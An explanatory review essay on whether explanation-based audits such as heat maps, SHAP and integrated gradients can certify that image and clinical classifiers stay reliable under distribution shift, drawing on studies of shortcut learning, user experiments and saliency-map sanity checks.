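# Can explanation-based audits certify that a learning system will be reliable outside its training distribution?

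## What would it mean to certify a learning system from its explanations?

In an explanation-based audit, an auditor judges whether a machine-learning model can be trusted by examining how it reaches its outputs as well as how often they are right. The auditor may look at which parts of an X-ray image a diagnostic model relies on, trace what a model's internal parts compute, or read the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. If the basis for the model's outputs looks sound, the auditor concludes that the model is fit for use. Whether that conclusion can extend beyond the data the auditor examined depends partly on what "certify" means.

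Explanation-based audits are one kind of AI audit. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, cites the Marquand House Collective, the group behind a 2026 MIT Press book on the subject, which defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. One of the most common methods is to collect pairs of inputs and outputs and look for patterns of error or bias. This requires only black-box access, which lets the auditor run the model and see its outputs. Explanation-based audits often also require white-box access, which includes the model's parameters, training procedure and source code.

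### Training, testing and distribution shift

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, developers collect example inputs paired with their right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit those answers. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) point out that programmers write the rules of conventional software as code, which an inspector can compare with a specification, whereas a learning procedure derives the rules from data. The specification therefore has to cover the data and the learning process too.

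A model can fit its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some examples aside before training and measure the model's errors on this held-out test set. The result is good evidence of how the model will perform in use only if the data in use come from the same probability distribution as the test data. A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs and how often each answer is correct for it. Let P be the distribution of the training and test data, and Q the distribution of the data in use. If P and Q are the same, the data in use are in-distribution. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift.

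Shifts take three main forms. The mix of familiar inputs may change, new kinds of input may appear, or the relation between input and right answer may change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) illustrates all three with a model that uses demographic data to predict whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. Accuracy might be lower in Maryland because the state has more people from groups that also live in West Virginia but that the model predicts badly, because it has people whose demographics are rare or absent in West Virginia, or because people with the same demographics have different chances of employment in the two states.

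To divide the loss of accuracy among these causes, Cai and colleagues construct a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs that are common in both states. They then move from West Virginia to Maryland in three steps and record the change in error at each. First, they keep West Virginia's outcomes and move from its population to the shared one. Second, they keep the shared population and replace West Virginia's outcomes with Maryland's. Third, they keep Maryland's outcomes and move from the shared population to Maryland's. The three changes add up to the whole loss. The second step makes sense only for inputs that occur in both states, because if an input never occurs in the training data, there is no earlier relation between input and outcome to compare with the new one.

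Researchers call it covariate shift when the frequencies of the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. This covers both a new mix of inputs and new kinds of input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, adds label shift, in which the frequencies of the answers change but the inputs that go with each answer look the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change.

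Real shifts usually combine several of these. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts of a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts before and after Covid-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some had a disease that no earlier record contained. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it shows that the inputs and the model's behaviour changed, but not that the model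 made more errors.

### What a certificate states

In the standard engineering sense that Tambon and colleagues adopt, certification is a procedure by which a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. For a learning system whose data may shift, the requirement needs two parts: a limit on error, and a statement of the conditions under which the limit holds. A certificate can then take the following form, where f is the model, error(f, Q) is the probability that f gives a wrong answer on an input from Q, ε is the limit, and S is a set of distributions:

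error(f, Q) ≤ ε for every Q in S.

A certificate consists of this statement and the grounds for believing it. The set S matters as much as the limit ε, because without a stated set there is nothing to certify. Suppose someone claims that a model is reliable on all data. If the model gets even one input wrong, some distribution puts all its probability on that input, and the model's error under that distribution is 100%. If the right answers can also change between distributions, even a model that makes no mistakes on today's data fails the test, because some distribution makes its answers wrong.

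Safety engineers make their claims relative to an operational design domain, a description of the system and the environment it is meant for. This domain can be wider than the data the model learnt from. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. Chinese signs are outside the domain, but a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, so the safety claim covers that sign whether or not the model has learnt to recognise it.

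In the narrowest case, S contains only P, and a held-out test is enough to support a certificate. Suppose a model makes no errors on 3,000 independent test inputs from P. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.1%. Medicine uses the same calculation, called the rule of three, to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit after n patients without an event as 3/n, for n above 30. The exact calculation requires 29 error-free trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

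Suppose the model fails on every photograph taken in fog and is right on everything else, and that foggy photographs make up 0.1% of the test distribution. Its error under P is then 0.1%, about the limit that the test supports. A sample of 3,000 contains three foggy photographs on average, but about one sample in twenty contains none, which is the risk that 95% confidence allows. If we then use the model where 20% of photographs show fog, its error is 20%. The original test was sound, but its bound applied only to P, and foggy photographs are 200 times as common under Q.

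A larger test of the same design lowers the limit on error for rare kinds of input only slowly. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, but the limit then depends on the number of cases in the subgroup. If the test included three foggy photographs and the system made no errors on them, the upper limit on its error rate in fog would still be 63%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 foggy photographs, and would have to draw some three million inputs from P to find them by chance. A tester who already suspects that fog causes errors can collect foggy photographs directly, but that doesn't help with kinds of input that nobody suspects.

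There are also statistical methods for unsuspected failures, but they still depend on a stated distribution. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the total probability of all the failure types that testing has not yet revealed. The bound was checked on samples of 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961, which served as the target distribution, so the true probability was known. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions that any inference from test to use must meet: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in use, and success must not depend on the particular items in the test. The 3,000 clean results meet only the condition on sample size. Theorists have therefore looked for bounds on the error under Q in terms of the error under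 P and a measure of the shift between them, as in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026).

The set S also needs a more detailed description than "similar" data, because the direction of a shift can matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of clinical models, found that moving models from community to academic hospitals harmed their performance, but moving them from academic to community hospitals did not.

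### Why equal test scores leave the question open

The model with the best held-out score may not be the safest choice under shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. If these models behave differently under shift, the developer cannot tell from the score which of them the pipeline has returned.

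The simplest case that D'Amour and colleagues consider is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time D for which they remain infectious. In the early weeks, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of 4 days fits the early curve as well as a β of 0.35 with a D of 10 days, because both give a growth rate of 0.25. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 36% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the arbitrary starting value of the fitting procedure determined which pair it returned.

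Neural networks show the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, varying only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger network pre-trained on about 300 million images did better on average but still showed this pattern.

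The medical cases in the same work are closer to what an auditor might face. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions gave risk estimates of nearly identical quality for each of the four familiar cameras, but of clearly different quality for the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but the difference in variation was larger than D'Amour and colleagues would expect from sampling noise.

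In an underspecified problem, a sounder model may score just as well on P as one that relies on a misleading cue. This differs from the more familiar problem in which the cue improves the score on P, so the best-scoring model uses it and a developer who wants a sounder model has to accept a lower score. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records, relying partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as much as physiology. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without time stamps scored just as well on the held-out data.

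If two models have the same score but follow different rules, looking inside them might reveal the difference. D'Amour and colleagues mainly recommend stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular requirement, but they also name explanations as a promising way to specify which of the equally good models a developer wants.

### The argument from explanation to reliability

Many audits use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a trained model has made its decision. The most common type is the attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels.

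*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a standard example, a model that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so the model can score well by using the background. The background is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on this shortcut fails on a landbird beside a lake. Suppose an auditor inspects heat maps for a few hundred photographs, the audit set, and finds the high scores on the birds' bodies. The auditor concludes that the model recognises birds by their anatomy and will continue to do so in places where it has never been used.

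The step from the heat maps to this conclusion rests on four premises:

1. *Faithfulness*: the explanation describes what the model computes on the audited inputs.
2. *Judgement*: the auditor can tell a sound rule from an unsound one.
3. *Persistence*: the model goes on using the same rule on new inputs.
4. *Validity*: the rule still gives right answers in the new setting.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold. Faithfulness fails if the heat map highlights the bird but the output depends on the water. Judgement fails if the map accurately shows that the model relies on plumage colour, and an auditor who knows little about birds accepts a colour that happens to be common among the waterbirds in the collection. Persistence fails if the model uses anatomy whenever the bird is in plain view but falls back on the background when fog hides it. Validity fails if the model always applies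 a rule such as "long legs mean a waterbird", which may work well in the wetlands where the photographs come from but gives wrong answers on a savannah with long-legged landbirds.

Persistence and validity connect the argument to the formula for a certificate. If the model follows the rule on some input, and the rule gives the right answer there, the model is right. An error therefore requires that the model departs from the rule or that the rule is wrong, and for any distribution Q:

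error(f, Q) ≤ (probability under Q that the model departs from the rule) + (probability under Q that the rule is wrong).

To certify the model, the auditor needs grounds to believe that this sum is at most ε for every Q in the stated set S. It is not enough to observe that the model "mostly" follows a sound rule on the audit set, because departures from the rule that make up 0.1% of cases under P can make up 20% under Q, as in the example of the foggy photographs.

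The argument depends equally on faithfulness and judgement, although neither appears in the inequality. If the explanation is not faithful, the auditor has identified a rule that the model does not follow, and claims about that rule's persistence or validity do not apply to the model. An auditor who has identified the right rule still needs judgement to have grounds for calling it sound. If a premise fails, the audit does not support a certificate, and any support must come from elsewhere. The model may still work well for reasons that the auditor has misunderstood.

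## What have explanation audits caught, and what do they miss?

Explanation-based audits have exposed serious flaws in models with excellent test scores. Researchers often call such a flaw a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. Hans was right about 90% of the time because he could read the answer from the questioner's reactions (Samek and Müller, 2019, in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). He failed when he could not see the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*). Similarly, a model that relies on a shortcut does well only while the cue is present.

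### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes an image by statistics of its small patches. The other was a deep neural network that had already learnt from a much larger collection. Their scores for horses were almost the same, with an average precision of 80.45% for the older model and 81.60% for the network. (Average precision measures how reliably a model ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't.)

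To find out what each model relied on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's output score and works backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_i is the relevance of unit i, and z_ij is its contribution to unit j in the next layer. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, the two units that sent them get 4 and 2 of that relevance. At the end every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the output.

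Lapuschkin and colleagues compared heat maps from a neural network and an older model that both classified pictures of horses. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The older model's highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about 20% of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of use. When the researchers cut the tag out of a picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps alone because they show directly that the tag changes the output.

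A held-out test could not have revealed the problem, because the test photographs came from the same source and carried the same tags. The older model also recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to sort heat maps, because people can inspect only so many one at a time. They compute a heat map for every picture in a category, shrink the maps to the same small size, and group them by similarity using a standard technique called spectral clustering. The technique also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump in the series suggests that the groups are clearly separate. An analyst then looks at a few groups instead of the whole collection. The older model's heat maps for horses fell into four groups: one for horses with riders, one for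 hurdles and other equestrian equipment, one for tags on upright pictures, and one for tags on wide pictures.

The same analysis found a flaw in the network. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had filled the margins by repeating the pixels at the edge of each photograph. Around an aeroplane, this produced a margin of plain blue sky, which the network had learnt to use. Changing how the margins were filled strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this flaw when they earlier inspected heat maps from all 20 categories by eye.

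### Markings on chest X-rays

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way and examined what they had learnt. Like those groups, they combined X-rays from different sources, with 408 images of infected patients from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 images of other patients from a single American hospital. Source and class therefore matched exactly, so a model could separate the classes using any systematic difference between the sources, medical or not.

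On X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the models lost half their predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues tested other possible causes. Simpler models lost as much, so the network's complexity did not cause the drop. The Spanish positives might also have been harder to detect, because their labels came from laboratory tests and some of the X-rays might show no sign of the disease. But the drop remained when they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had seen such signs.

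The heat maps pointed to a more likely cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the markers that show which side of the body is which. These markers differed in style between the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the models' estimated odds of Covid-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

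In this case, the test at other hospitals revealed a problem, and the explanations helped to identify it. But DeGrave and colleagues also found cues that such a test could miss. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about equally well in both collections. If either is related to infection in both places, a model can use it as a shortcut and still score well at the new hospital. Audits can reveal such a shortcut even when an external test does not, which is a strong argument for using them. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to examine explanations before they use such a model on patients.

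### Flaws in models that learn without labels

Many current systems start from unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from data without being given the right answers. Developers reuse the model's internal representation of the data for many other tasks, so a flaw in it can spread to all of them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports such flaws in several widely used models.

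One of these was PubMedCLIP, a model of medical images. Kauffmann and colleagues used its representation to train a Covid-19 classifier whose accuracy on test X-rays, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every image from the American hospital correctly, but wrongly reported Covid-19 in 40% of the negative images from the other source. The researchers then used a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two images as similar, and found that PubMedCLIP matched pairs of positive X-rays by the text printed on them. Unlike the comparison of error rates, this method didn't require knowing where each image came from.

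General-purpose image models had similar problems. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted the logo into every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in photographs of fish rather than to the fish. On a balanced set of pictures that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%.

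In Kauffmann and colleagues' study of factory inspection, the explanation pointed to a failure under distribution shift before the data changed. The model compares a photograph of a product with photographs of faultless ones and reports a defect if the pixels differ too much. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but some of the defect score came from the background. The researchers separated the contributions by level of detail and traced the background's share mainly to very fine variation between neighbouring pixels.

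The researchers then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a version that also smooths them. This improved image quality but removed the fine variation that had been adding to the scores. The scores fell, and the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. A more sophisticated detector also became noticeably less accurate. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found that every detector it examined relied on irrelevant cues in at least some cases.

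### Flaws that heat maps can hide

A heat map shows which parts of an image influence the model's output, so it works best for cues confined to one part of the image, such as a tag. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that attributions can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size or position, or to the colours of the whole image. Attributions also can't highlight something that is missing from the image, even if the model bases its decision on that absence.

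Digital pathology, in which models examine scanned slides of tissue, has many misleading cues that are spread across the whole image. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that large pathology models encode differences between scanners and in how laboratories prepare tissue, and that this severely reduces their diagnostic accuracy. A difference in staining affects the tumour as well as the rest of the slide, so a heat map that highlights the tumour may look right to a pathologist even if the model is responding to the stain.

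The X-ray collections contain similar cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained separate networks to detect different kinds of shortcut. For example, if a network that responds only to sharpness can tell positive images from negative ones, the collection contains a sharpness shortcut. The paper reports shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast affect how the lungs look as well as the edges of the image, so a heat map centred on the lungs would not rule out these shortcuts.

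Sound recordings can also contain spurious cues. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model that reached 97.2% accuracy on the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings. They became suspicious because accuracy on comparable collections was around 80%. When they retrained the model on only the silent parts of the recordings, it reached 98.9%. After they removed steady background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on the silences fell to 63.1%. The model had apparently learnt differences in the recording conditions. They discovered this by removing the speech that the model should have needed, without using explanations. An attribution method might well have given the speech high scores, since the same noise was present while people spoke.

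### Can auditors recognise a flaw they do not expect?

Explanation audits assume that the auditor can tell a sound rule from an unsound one, which requires knowledge of the subject. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model that predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from the speed of production instead of the forces applied to the metal. An auditor who doesn't know how the metal is worked might think speed is a sensible cue. Whether a rule is sound also depends on the task. The water behind a bird is the right evidence for classifying birds by habitat, but a shortcut for classifying them by anatomy.

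Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut the user does not already suspect. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays, and dog photographs by adding a hospital tag or stripes to the training images of one class, or by blurring the background. They then added the same cue to images the model had assigned to other classes. If this moved more than 85% of them into the altered class, they counted the model as flawed. If it moved fewer than 10%, for every cue and every class, they counted the model as normal.

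The researchers first compared heat maps from four attribution methods with an ideal map of the cue, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. For a flawed model that estimated bone age from hand X-rays with a tag, the scores were between 0.65 and 0.81, so an auditor who already suspected the tag could confirm it. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps barely indicated the cue even when the researchers knew where to look.

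The heat maps also gave false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged X-rays to the normal model, which ignored the tag, its heat maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag. An auditor could reject a good model on this evidence. The false alarms also raise the separate problem of whether attributions are faithful.

To simulate an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only X-rays without it, the researchers compared the flawed model's heat maps on such images with the normal model's. Similar maps would give the auditor no warning. The similarity was 0.75 for one method but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three, so the maps from those three did differ. But an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and would have to recognise the difference as a sign of a flaw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative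 conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from flawed and normal models, which can show that the explanations differ, but not that a person would notice the flaw.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw heat maps, some saw scores for how much the model depended on named concepts such as floppy ears, some saw the training examples that had most influenced the output, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned a random subset of participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

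| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed model. People who saw heat maps or concept scores rated it one point below the normal model, but still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale. The influential examples lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. Even with a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected the flawed model. Those scores cover only the concepts someone has chosen to test, so an auditor who never thinks of the tag gets no score for it.

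Earlier user studies that Adebayo and colleagues cite also found limited benefits. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) showed people simple models of house prices and the weight given to each feature, but people still had difficulty spotting the models' mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that heat maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them little help in predicting its output on new images. The second result matters for certification because an auditor who approves a model is predicting how it will behave on new inputs.

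The discovery of the copyright tag, which nobody had suspected, seems to conflict with these results, but it was made under unusually favourable conditions. The tag was easy to see, always near the same corner, and present in a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers could also compare two models and edit pictures to check their suspicion. Participants in the experiment could only look and give a rating, and about a quarter of them were unfamiliar with machine learning, so experienced auditors might do better. But more time would not have helped the participants much with the blurred backgrounds, which the heat maps barely indicated.

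Automation can reduce the need to guess the cue in advance, but only for some cues. Adebayo and colleagues tested a method that divides images into segments and proposes the segments as concepts to test. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted heat maps into groups, which reveals a shortcut most easily when the shortcut produces a recurring pattern in the maps.

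Bender and colleagues instead make the auditor's question easier by using a generator to edit an image until the model changes its answer, then asking an expert whether the relevant feature has changed. Suppose a model that identifies blond hair has learnt to associate it with women. The generator may turn a photograph of a blond woman into one of a blond man, for which the model no longer reports blond hair. The expert only has to see that the hair is still blond, without having to suspect beforehand that the model uses sex as a cue.

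Bender and colleagues suggest that the share of the generator's edits that an expert accepts can indicate how well the model will perform on realistic data. They tried the method on five datasets, including images of rat ovaries from chemical toxicity tests. Human feedback becomes impractical for thousands of images, so they also describe automatic substitutes, such as a second model trained on data without the shortcut. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would not usually have such a model. The method also depends on the generator, because an expert can't object to an edit that the generator never makes.

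### What a clean audit is worth

Refuting a claim of reliability takes much less evidence than supporting one. A single distribution in the stated set S on which the error exceeds the limit refutes a certificate. For the older horse classifier, photographs without copyright tags might be such a distribution. Samek and Müller point out that an explanation can sometimes reveal this kind of flaw from a single image, whereas measuring accuracy takes a large test set. They also mention certification as a possible use of explanations, but leave the details to future work.

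An audit that finds nothing supports the model only to the extent that it would have found a flaw if there had been one. Published discoveries show that audits sometimes find flaws, but not how often, because when an audit misses a flaw, usually nobody learns of it. The padding around the aeroplanes is an exception, because the same researchers later re-examined the network with another method.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should change our confidence. Let p be the share of models that are flawed, c the share of flawed models that the audit catches, and w the share of good models that it wrongly rejects. Then:

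P(flawed | passed) = (1 − c)p / [(1 − c)p + (1 − w)(1 − p)]

Suppose 30% of models are flawed, and the audit catches 60% of flawed models and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Of 1,000 models, 300 are flawed, and 120 of these pass. Of the 700 good models, 630 pass. Of the 750 models that pass, 120 are flawed, or 16%, compared with 30% of all models. The audit rejects the other 250 models, of which 180, or 72%, are flawed. A rejection is stronger evidence than a pass, but it still needs a check, such as moving the tag to another picture.

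With the other numbers unchanged, the audit would have to catch about 89% of flawed models for a pass to bring the chance of a flaw below 5%, and about 98% to bring it below 1%. If it caught only 10% of flawed models, the same share as it wrongly rejects among good ones, the chance of a flaw after a pass would still be 30%. Heat maps might be nearly this uninformative for a cue such as blur.

A second audit helps if it can find flaws that the first one missed. If the two audits' errors are independent, 7.8% of the models that pass both are flawed, but the figure stays at 16% if the second audit gives the same result as the first on every model. Two teams that look at the same kind of heat map are likely to miss many of the same flaws, so using a different method for the second audit helps more than having another team repeat the same one.

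The average catch rate can also hide large differences between kinds of flaw. Suppose that half of the 300 flawed models use an obvious cue, which the audit catches 90% of the time, and half use a hidden one, which it catches 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, and 120 flawed models pass. Of these, 15 use the obvious cue and 105 use the hidden one, so the flaws that remain after the audit are mostly of the kind it is bad at finding.

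These percentages are invented for the example. To measure a real catch rate, researchers have to plant flaws in models and count how many the auditors find, as Adebayo and colleagues did in simplified form. The result applies only to flaws like the planted ones. An auditor who finds every planted hospital tag still has no measured catch rate for differences in staining, recording noise, or a cue that nobody thought to plant.

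## Do post-hoc explanations describe what the model really computes?

In the experiment with planted flaws, heat maps partly highlighted a hospital tag that the normal model ignored. Knowing more about X-rays would not have protected an auditor from this false alarm, because the explanation itself misrepresented what the model computed, which is a failure of faithfulness. Accounts of a model's internal mechanisms and the reasoning that a language model writes down can also be unfaithful, but attributions such as heat maps are easier to test because they come from explicit formulas.

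### How attribution methods compute their scores

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient can miss a feature that matters. If a model's risk score rises with the dose of a drug up to a dose of 1 and then stays level, the gradient is zero for a patient on a dose of 2, although the score would be lower without the drug.

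Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, avoids this problem by comparing the input x with a baseline b. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

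IG_j(x) = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here j is the feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the patient on a dose of 2, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, which is how much the drug adds to the risk score.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the explained input and the other features take values from a collection of baseline examples. The score of feature j is then

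φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where p is the number of features and the sum covers every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in output when feature j joins the set. The first bracket weights these changes so that φ_j is the average change over all the orders in which the features could join.

Suppose a bank's model predicts the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, using only income and credit history. The average prediction over the baseline examples is 50%. It is 60% with the applicant's income filled in, 54% with the credit history filled in, and 80% with both. Income adds 10 points if it is filled in first and 26 if it is filled in second, so its score, the average of the two, is 18. Credit history adds 4 or 20 points, so its score is 12.

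With 20 features, the formula already needs more than a million sets, so software estimates the scores from a sample of the sets. For images, it usually blocks out pixels in groups.

The two scores in the loan example add up to 30, the difference between the applicant's 80% and the average of 50%. This property is called completeness, and integrated gradients has it too. In general, if X is drawn from the baseline,

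Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Both methods also satisfy linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. People often cite completeness and linearity as reasons to trust these methods.

### Does the explanation change when the model does?

An explanation that depends on what a model has learnt should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on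 new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the right labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network to give cleaner pictures, failed. Its maps did not change however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. When they trained a network on shuffled labels for handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

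Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, so the correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to about zero. The maps still looked alike when compared only by the size of the scores. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input's shape remains visible even when the gradients are random.

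The researchers also ran an edge detector, a standard image filter that traces outlines without using a model. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. An auditor who sees an outlined bird may take it as evidence that the model recognises birds by their anatomy, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

These tests became a common check on new methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a method designed with them in mind. It also shows that layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright tag on the horse photographs, produced maps that kept the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version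 of SHAP for neural networks, were sensitive to the parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the parameter test on its own maps.

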